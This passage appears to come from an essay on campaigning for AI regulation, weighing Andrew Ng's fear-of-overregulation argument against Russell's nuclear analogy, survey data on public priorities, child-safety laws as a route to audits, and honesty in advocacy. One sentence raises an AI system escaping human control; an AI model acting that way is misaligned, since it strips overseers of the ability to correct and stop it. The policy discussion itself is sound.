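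His main worry is that exaggerated fear produces bad laws. He says that oil companies spent years encouraging fear of nuclear power, which held back nuclear plants and led to millions of early deaths from air pollution caused by other fuels. Russell draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same industry. He says that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima severely curtailed its growth, so people lost the benefits of nuclear power because engineers had not dealt with the risks. Both explanations can be partly true, because harm came both from the accidents, which gave people a reason to be afraid, and from fear that exceeded the danger.

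Ng's objection needs an answer even though his companies depend on people's willingness to use AI. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people support regulation of AI when asked, but rank AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, similarly argues that large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but "it isn't yet extremely important to them". In a democracy, lobbyists and officials can settle such a low-priority issue without much public interference. Campaigners who want public pressure therefore have to begin with something the public cares about.

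They also argue that safeguards introduced for one reason can serve another. If a chatbot played a part in a child's death, a government might require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could use the same powers against more dangerous systems. The forum post gives the example of Molly Russell, a British schoolgirl whose death drew attention to harmful material on Instagram. Parliament later passed the Online Safety Act, which covers much more than the content she saw, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* draws a comparison with climate campaigners, who connected traffic pollution in people's streets with a danger to the whole planet.

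Trippenbach and colleagues admit that this may not happen. A government might respond to public anger with age limits and parental controls, then do nothing more. Neither measure would help if an AI system escaped human control.

Writers normally choose which of their true points to make first, and a person who worries about both jobs and extinction isn't deceiving anyone by starting with jobs. Campaigners become deceptive when they exaggerate a harm they don't much care about, or conceal what they hope a new law will do. Ng suggests asking whether people hold a consistent position or just promote whatever concern will sway the public at the moment. Bostrom and Russell do well by that standard. They have described the same danger for over a decade, even though the surveys suggest that another subject would have appealed more to the public.
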